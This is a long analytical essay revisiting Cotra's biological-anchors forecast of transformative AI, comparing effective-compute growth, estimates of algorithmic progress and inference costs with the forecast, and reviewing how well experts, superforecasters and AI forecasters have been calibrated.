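The size of the largest training run has become a poorer guide to progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, but OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still did much better, scoring 150 to GPT-4.5's 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI gives Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run, a score of 147.

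Cotra's model counts only the final training run, but AI companies now spend much of their money on other things. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026.

### Two comparisons of effective compute

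Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The essay takes its data from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. But Crox's own figures are 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold actual growth.

The observed figures differ only slightly. Astral Codex Ten and Crox both assume that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten multiplies this gain by 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, while Crox uses four- to fivefold growth and takes roughly the lower end.

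The gap between the expected figures is harder to explain. Cotra's rates for spending, chip prices and algorithms multiply to about 2.5, the same as Crox's figure for Davidson. The essay's 3.6 may be a slip, because the essay gives the same number for the observed growth in physical compute.

The gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold yearly growth is a factor of three a year, which compounds over six years to 3⁶, or 729, nearly three orders of magnitude. By 2026, effective compute had reached the level that 3.6-fold growth would have produced in about 2031. With Crox's figures, the gap is a factor of 4.8 a year and about 12,000 after six years, and the forecast would have reached the 2026 level in 2036.

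These comparisons are unfair to Cotra's forecast up to 2025, because the 2.5 applies to her model only after spending on one run reaches $1 billion. Comparing levels in 2025 is fairer. She expected 4×10²⁶ FLOP and a fourfold gain from algorithms since 2020, or 1.6×10²⁷ effective FLOP. If algorithms actually improved threefold a year, they gained a factor of 243 in five years, and Grok 4 comes to 1.2×10²⁹ effective FLOP, about 76 times what she expected. Algorithms account for a factor of 61 in that gap, and physical compute for only 1.25.

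She assumed that physical compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, but so far it has grown fivefold a year. If that trend lasts, her assumed growth rate will prove too low.

### What changed in the update of Davidson's model

When Crox put the faster growth rates into Davidson's model, the date at which AI could do all economically valuable tasks moved from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then changed the training requirement too, which moved it to late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and research and averaging over several scenarios, Crox arrived at 2030.

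Epoch AI measured the growth rates, but the new requirement is mostly a judgement. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so going from 2.5% takes a little over five. This gives a requirement of about 2×10³² FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ Davidson assumed.

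Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to base on data and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. In the most cautious scenario, with 1% and a wider gap to full automation, the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP and full automation arrives in the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten writes that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, but leaves out that about half of the change comes from the 2.5% guess.

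### Why Cotra's rate for algorithms was too low

Cotra based her rate on a study of the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The study implied an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year, which she lowered to about 1.3×.

Her caution accounted for the smaller part of the error. Over six years, her rate of 1.3× gives a fivefold gain, the study's original 1.7× gives 22-fold and 3× gives 729-fold. Even with the study's rate, her estimate would have been more than 30 times too low. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

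Cotra's halving times of two to three years correspond to gains of 1.26× to 1.41× a year. If we treat this as a 68% range, as Shlyakhter did with energy forecasts, a threefold yearly gain is 14 standard uncertainties from its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. None of the gene estimates missed by as much. This reading is severe, though, because Cotra didn't present the figures as a probability range and said she had done very little research on the question.

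### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure is uncertain. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. They usually count improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

A 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI collects the main estimates. Two statistical studies, by Ho and colleagues in 2024 and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in 2025, found that the compute needed falls about 3× a year. A second study by Ho and colleagues, in 2025, used several methods and put the fall at between 6× and 20× a year.

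The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of many scores on an index of ability, MIRI picks out the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly saving. The median slope is 16× a year, while an average that weights the scores by judgement is about 60×. The same data give answers almost four times apart, depending on how one combines the slopes.

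| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10× | 2–400× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler fit | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025, forecast for the next year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
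| Epoch AI newsletter, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

These ranges are much wider than those in most of the brain-compute estimates, and they all overlap with one another. The 2024 study's range widened when its data were updated, but its central estimate stayed at 3×.

The main difficulty is a lack of data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly everything right on a given test, so few tests cover a long period. A trend fitted to only two or three models can be absurdly steep. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

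Statistical models need strong assumptions. One falsely assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could greatly change the estimated rate of progress in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Some of the measured savings may also not apply to Cotra's forecast, which concerned the compute needed to reach an ability that no model had. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but somebody has to train the larger model first. MIRI's 60× is explicitly a figure for catching up, so it probably overstates progress towards a new level of ability.

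The savings may also depend on scale. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, and nearly all now use the transformer. In experiments described in the newsletter, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. If this is right, much of developers' apparent progress came from larger training runs rather than from new algorithms. The 20,000 is a rough guess, however, because 10²³ FLOP is more than six orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

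*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes the most sceptical case. It estimates that core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. That rate is almost the same as Cotra's. The essay attributes the rest of the apparent progress to better data, to adapting software to particular chips, and to counting some gains twice, once as hardware and once as algorithms.

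As a check, the essay compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matches it on one set of tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, adaptation to chips 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

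Cotra's model needs the total fall in the compute required, whatever its cause, so gains from better data are included. Her estimate of 1.3× a year was probably too low, since the bottom of each range in the table is higher and nanochat gives 1.9×, but the size of the error is unclear. The newsletter's best guess of 10× a year would be a millionfold gain over six years, while 1.9× a year would be about 47-fold.

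Gains this large would also reach the limits that Cotra set on algorithmic progress, which range from 10-fold to 100,000-fold depending on the anchor. At 3× a year, progress would have passed the lowest limit by 2023, and at 10× a year it would have reached the highest by 2025.

### Frontier training runs against the anchors

Cotra's biological anchors are estimates of the training FLOP required with 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with today's models depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Without any adjustment for that progress, the 5×10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 is a twentieth of the lowest anchor's median, which is 10²⁸ FLOP and based on a human lifetime. Developers have probably used more compute than that in a training run since, and if the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after July 2025, it would use about 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

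The table applies four rates of algorithmic progress to each figure, over five years for Grok 4 and six years for the extrapolated run.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Grok 4, effective FLOP | Extrapolated 2026 run, effective FLOP | Anchor medians the 2026 run has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 2×10²⁷ | 3×10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 3× | 10²⁹ | 4×10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 10× | 5×10³¹ | 5×10³³ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome |
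| 20× | 2×10³³ | 3×10³⁵ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

The largest run has passed one, three or four of the six anchors, depending on the rate. The uncertainty about algorithms spans seven orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows, more than the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and no system has yet had that much impact. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees. This was a test at one small organization, and models that fail it can still do expert work in particular fields, as the strongest now do in mathematics and programming.

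As long as no transformative AI exists, the test can rule out only low requirements. If algorithms improve 3× a year, it has ruled out little more than the lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at 5%, so her distribution barely changes. If they improve 10× a year, developers have already passed the medians of anchors that together had about a third of the weight. If a transformative AI still hasn't appeared, more of the remaining probability lies with the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Faster progress in algorithms therefore brings the forecast date closer, but it also makes low requirements look less likely.

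Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor, at least the version based on tasks of a few seconds, is already ruled out. It cites METR, a research group that measures how long tasks take people and whether AI can complete them. By February 2026, models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were completing tasks that take several hours, and were close to completing ones that take a full day. But Cotra's horizon concerns the tasks used to train a model, and a model trained mostly on short tasks might later complete long ones, so METR's results don't directly show which of her horizons is right.

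Models of the GPT type have also kept improving, contrary to Yudkowsky's suspicion that they would stop not far beyond GPT-3. Scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Progress sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Astral Codex Ten considers the training too small a change to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. It could also be seen as a smaller example of what he had in mind, since it sped up progress in a way that Cotra's model, which tracks only training compute and algorithms, did not include.

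### What it costs to run a current model

We can also check the brain-compute estimates directly, by calculating the FLOP/s at which a current model does its work. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter it uses by another number and adds the result to a running total. That takes two FLOP per parameter:

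FLOP/s = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

Many models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token. The companies with the strongest models don't publish these numbers, so the last row of the table assumes a trillion parameters per token, about sixty times as many as Qwen 3.5 Plus uses. The speed of 50 tokens per second, about ten times as fast as a person reads, is also an assumption.

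| Model | Index score | Parameters used per token | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145 | 3 billion | 6×10⁹ | 3×10¹¹ |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 147 | 17 billion | 3.4×10¹⁰ | 1.7×10¹² |
| Assumed frontier model | about 162 | 1 trillion | 2×10¹² | 10¹⁴ |

Qwen 3.5 Plus has about the same score as Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the assumed frontier model would do no more arithmetic per second than one V100, a chip that cost $10,000 in 2020. But the model would not fit in the V100's memory, and in practice memory limits the speed of large models more than arithmetic does.

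The formula leaves out the computation needed to process the text the model reads, and the extra computation needed to relate each new token to a long document. A tenfold allowance for the two together raises the last row to 10¹⁵. Running a hundred copies of the model in parallel takes a hundred times as much computation, but slowing a single copy to human reading speed lowers the figure tenfold.

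This result is an upper bound on the compute needed for the tasks the model does well, because a more efficient program might do them with less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AI with human abilities would need 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. For expert work in mathematics and programming, their estimate is too high by at least five orders of magnitude, even with the tenfold allowance. Cotra's assumption was also high for such work. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that her human-level AI, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, would need a giant supercomputer just to run.

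Carlsmith's judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain fits this evidence, which doesn't count strongly against either end of Carlsmith's range. The smaller Qwen models do a lot of useful work at under 10¹³ FLOP/s, but they do much less than a brain does, so they don't show that the whole range is too high. Language models can't test estimates of what the brain itself computes, or of what it would take to copy one in detail, because those estimates are answers to different questions.

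The check also covers only part of what people do. A language model writing a proof isn't guiding a body through a crowded room or processing everything the eyes take in, and it doesn't remember last month's work unless someone gives it notes. If proofs and programs take up a tenth of the brain's capacity, scaling up the assumed frontier model gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. If they take up a thousandth, it gives 10¹⁷. Nobody has measured this fraction, and Moravec's comparison of Deep Blue with Kasparov also depended on an unmeasured fraction.

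The formula's largest omission is learning. A brain's FLOP/s include the computation it uses to learn, but most of a language model's learning happens in training, which the formula ignores. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 32 years. To match that total in the same time, the brain would have to run at 5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, five times the top of Carlsmith's range. Perhaps the brain does compute that much, or perhaps people learn far more from each operation than language models do with today's training methods. Language models also learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the two totals don't cover the same learning.

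## Experts who gave forecasts and ranges that were later scored

Cotra's forecast of effective compute for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 76, but one forecaster's error is weak evidence of how far to trust others. Researchers have asked hundreds or thousands of people for probabilities or ranges and scored their answers against the truth.

In laboratory studies, people give ranges that are too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when psychologists asked for 98% ranges, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them instead of 2%. Weather forecasters did much better. They had given probabilities every day for years, but the reviewers could not tell whether this practice explained their success or whether tomorrow's weather is easier to judge.

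### Sixty thousand judgements by national security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials whose work requires them to judge uncertain claims. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and took the survey between 2015 and 2023 while studying at four defence colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the probability that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, so Friedman could score the answers immediately.

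When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. At two other levels of confidence, their record can be compared with those of 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one group of officials, and of the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers forecast world events.

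| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online recruits | True for Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The contest used different questions, so its better record may partly reflect easier ones.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25.

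The statements the officials rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out that knowledge. Someone who gives a 90% chance to statements that are true 57% of the time scores about 0.35 on them, while someone who gives them a 57% chance scores about 0.245, and lower scores are better. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

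A brief warning about overconfidence slightly improved officials' scores. Before the survey, Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took about two minutes. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it (lower is better), and nearly all the gain came from giving less extreme probabilities. The average official who read the warning would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. Each person took only one survey, so the study could not measure how long the effect lasts.

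These were quick answers to survey questions, whereas Carlsmith and Cotra wrote long reports. Careful work by professionals has a more mixed record. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found underconfidence, and a smaller study of American analysts that found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

### Ranges that are too narrow and forecasts that lean one way

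Friedman's officials were too sure in both directions. Statements they gave only a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely the reverse was. The two groups' average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 questions in this part of the study, such pairs added up to 110% on average.

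Numerical forecasts can go wrong in two ways. If the ranges are too narrow, the true values fall outside them on both sides, and widening the ranges would fix the problem. If forecasters share a bias, the true values fall mostly on one side, and shifting every range in that direction would help more than widening it.

Ranges can sometimes be shown to be too narrow before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what percentage of participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers will be wrong whatever happens, whereas calibrated readers would be wrong 10% of the time. A range of 0% to 100% would have been certain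 to contain the answer. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought AI was a fad. However, the readers chose to take part, and many may not have been experts.

### Tournament forecasts of the inputs to Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions covered the price of computation, spending on the largest training run and progress in algorithms, which are all inputs to Cotra's model. None covered the FLOP that training would require.

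Hadshar, who worked with the institute, put the superforecasters' medians into the model. It gave a 35% chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative AI by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, whereas Cotra's inputs gave about 46% by 2050. Compared with Cotra, the superforecasters expected computation to stay more expensive and companies to spend less on it, but algorithms to improve faster.

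By 2023, as Hadshar noted, some of the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 had already proved too low, although they had made them two years after Cotra's. OpenAI had spent an estimated $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, more than the superforecasters' median for the largest run by the end of 2024. The top of their 90% range (the 95th percentile) was about $70 million, and the most expensive runs have since cost hundreds of millions. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but it was probably off by a smaller factor than theirs.

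Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. For the AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
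| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters but were still surprised. These four outcomes all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four.

The same forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups' median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. So the tournament's forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology.

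Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so short-run scores are little help in deciding whose views about the distant future to trust.

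### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI, invited its readers to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of the 421 people who took part. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
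|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

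Progress was faster than the median forecast on five of the seven, but the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath missed only slightly. The largest error on the AI industry itself was in revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date; the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

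The table compares group medians with outcomes, so it can show whether forecasts tended to be too high or too low, but not whether people's ranges were too narrow. Medians also make individual forecasters look more accurate than they are. In the 2022 tournament, combining forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

Cotra came third of the 421. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had forecast revenue of $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure.

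### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra then gave ranges for 2026, including one for the time horizon measured by METR, the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the best AI completes half the time. The record was just under five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent progress had been faster, but she was not sure it would last, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

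In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the test had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. By early March, Cotra had decided that her forecast was much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, two and a half times her 80th percentile. The result should fall outside a 60% range four times in ten, so one miss would not show that she was overconfident, but her own guess moved far outside the range in less than two months.

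Her revenue forecast for the same three companies has held up better. She predicted $110 billion a year by December, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

Cotra also picked five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were well calibrated, AI would be expected to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably write a simple visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and Cotra was unsure whether it could organize a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, she counted only research worthy of a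 top mathematics journal as achieved "in spirit". No AI had organized a wedding or matched a top player at a complicated new card game. These results are consistent with her probabilities, though she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a wider set of forecasters, including superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

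Todd made his own forecasts on a panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had made a much better forecast eight months before Todd, for the end of 2025, which shows how much accuracy depends on who makes the forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

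For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his range. The other two forecasts were far too low. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse about one time in four. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published what seems to be an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

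Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, and Cotra did something similar with the time horizon. The midpoint is a reasonable best guess, but a narrow range around it can exclude the outcomes of both trends.

### AI 2027

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters compared how long each development took with how long they had predicted, and concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a leading company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach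 that value until October.

The exact figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The authors preferred to weight each category equally, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of what AI could do.

The scenario overestimated progress most on software repair, predicting that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. By October 2026, Todd estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which made it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, but their median date was later, so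 slower progress than the scenario doesn't mean that their probabilities were wrong.

### The direction of the errors

The forecasts of AI progress are clearer evidence of a shared bias than of narrow ranges. Superforecasters, the public and most AI researchers underestimated progress on test after test. The bias was weaker or absent among people who already expected rapid change. The AI Digest's readers were nearly right on several benchmarks, Cotra was too optimistic about most of them in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Revenue was the only measure that nearly all of these groups underestimated.

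There is less evidence on the width of ranges, because many of the scored forecasts were single numbers. The superforecasters' 90% range for training costs and Cotra's range for the time horizon both look too low and too narrow, and Carlini's readers gave ranges that cannot mostly be right. But these misses are not independent, because the same burst of progress could make many forecasts wrong in the same direction. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same ranges might have been too high.

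None of these studies scored a brain-compute estimate. The closest were the tournament's questions about the other inputs to Cotra's model. When Cotra compared the AI that beat Pokémon with a ten-year-old, she assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the child's brain. People who estimate the brain's compute have never had a correct answer to learn from, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and Friedman's officials could see their scores when the survey ended.

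## Widening the brain-compute range by the record of past errors

Nobody can directly measure the accuracy of the brain-compute estimates, so any correction for overconfidence has to come from other fields. Shlyakhter proposed collecting old estimates that resemble the new one, measuring how large their errors were relative to their stated uncertainties, and widening the new range to match. The correction's reliability depends on how closely the old estimates resemble the new one, and Shlyakhter admitted that the available records usually fit only partly.

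### Whether the old errors are a guide

Geneticists counted RNA fragments when they wanted to count genes, and six methods for the Planck constant shared one wrong input. Most brain-compute estimates also rely on an indirect measure and a shared assumption, because they convert counts of signals at synapses to FLOP with much the same simple model of a neuron. Bailey treats uncertainty in the theory used to interpret a measurement as a separate class, and notes that more data alone can't remove it. To get the radius of the proton from muonic hydrogen, an atom in which a heavier particle replaces the electron, physicists apply more than 20 theoretical corrections, and any of these could be wrong even if the measurement were perfect. Converting signals to FLOP introduces the same kind of error, and it accounts for half of the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range.

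Shlyakhter also suggested why stated uncertainties miss such errors in so many fields. An analyst has a certain scale of error in mind, ignores anything much smaller and adds up everything at that scale. Larger errors, such as using the wrong model, are left out because the analyst hasn't noticed them. This could happen as easily in estimating the brain's FLOP/s as in measuring the electron's mass.

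Brain-compute ranges are already far wider than anything in the physics record. The accepted mass of the electron moved by 3.3 times its stated uncertainty, a change of less than 0.005%. If Carlsmith's range has a standard uncertainty of two orders of magnitude, a miss of 3.3 standard uncertainties would put the figure off by a factor of about four million. But errors may not grow in proportion to the stated uncertainty. In orders of magnitude, the old figure for genes was 0.7 too high, the figure for glia was just over 1 too high, and the 2020 forecast of effective compute for 2025 was 1.9 too low. A range of two orders of magnitude either side would have covered all three errors, while a range of one would have covered only the gene count. The brain estimates could still be further off than any of these, since different models of the neuron give answers more than seven orders of magnitude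 apart.

Authors who call their figures rough may already have allowed for hidden errors. If so, widening their ranges again would count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. We can't tell from that warning how much to widen a range, but he also gave probabilities, which we can compare with a calculation.

The lack of an agreed true value is a harder problem, because without one nobody can work out how far an estimate missed. Carlsmith found no definition of the brain's FLOP/s that he considered clearly right. One of his tests was whether a definition, applied to a V100 chip, would give the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip performs. Counting the lowest level of activity fails this test, because simulating the chip's transistors takes far more FLOP/s than that. For forecasting AI, he thought the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems to match the brain's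 abilities was especially relevant. That quantity will have a true value once such systems exist, so the objection is weaker for estimates that explicitly target it.

Past errors can therefore show how much unforeseen errors affect the probability that a brain's work takes more than some number of FLOP/s, but they can't give the true probability.

### The chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s

If Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a 68% range around 10¹⁵, one standard uncertainty is two orders of magnitude. Shlyakhter also measured errors on a logarithmic scale in a worked example on the cancer risk to children who swallow benzene-contaminated soil. 10²¹ is six orders of magnitude above the middle of Carlsmith's range, or three standard uncertainties. A bell curve gives a probability of about 0.1% that the true value is above 10²¹.

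For large misses, Shlyakhter gives a quick approximation of the probability that the true value lies more than x stated uncertainties away in either direction:

P ≈ exp(−|x| / (0.7u + 0.6))

Here u measures how far true uncertainties tend to exceed stated ones, and the approximation holds when u is at least 1 and x is at least 3. For x = 3 and u = 1, the value that fitted physical measurements, the probability is exp(−3/1.3), or 10%. With u = 3, which fitted population and energy projections, it is exp(−3/2.7), or 33%. If misses are equally likely in both directions, the probabilities of a miss on the upper side are half as large, 5% and 16%.

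Reading the range as a 90% range makes the standard uncertainty smaller, because a 90% range extends 1.645 standard uncertainties either side. A 60% reading makes it larger. The table shows all three readings. The 60% row uses the full distribution because the approximation doesn't cover misses that small.

| If 10¹³–10¹⁷ is a | One standard uncertainty | Distance from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ | Above 10²¹, bell curve | u = 1 | u = 3 |
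|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 1.2 orders | 4.9 | 0.00004% | 1% | 8% |
| 68% range | 2 orders | 3.0 | 0.1% | 5% | 16% |
| 60% range | 2.4 orders | 2.5 | 0.6% | 8% | 19% |

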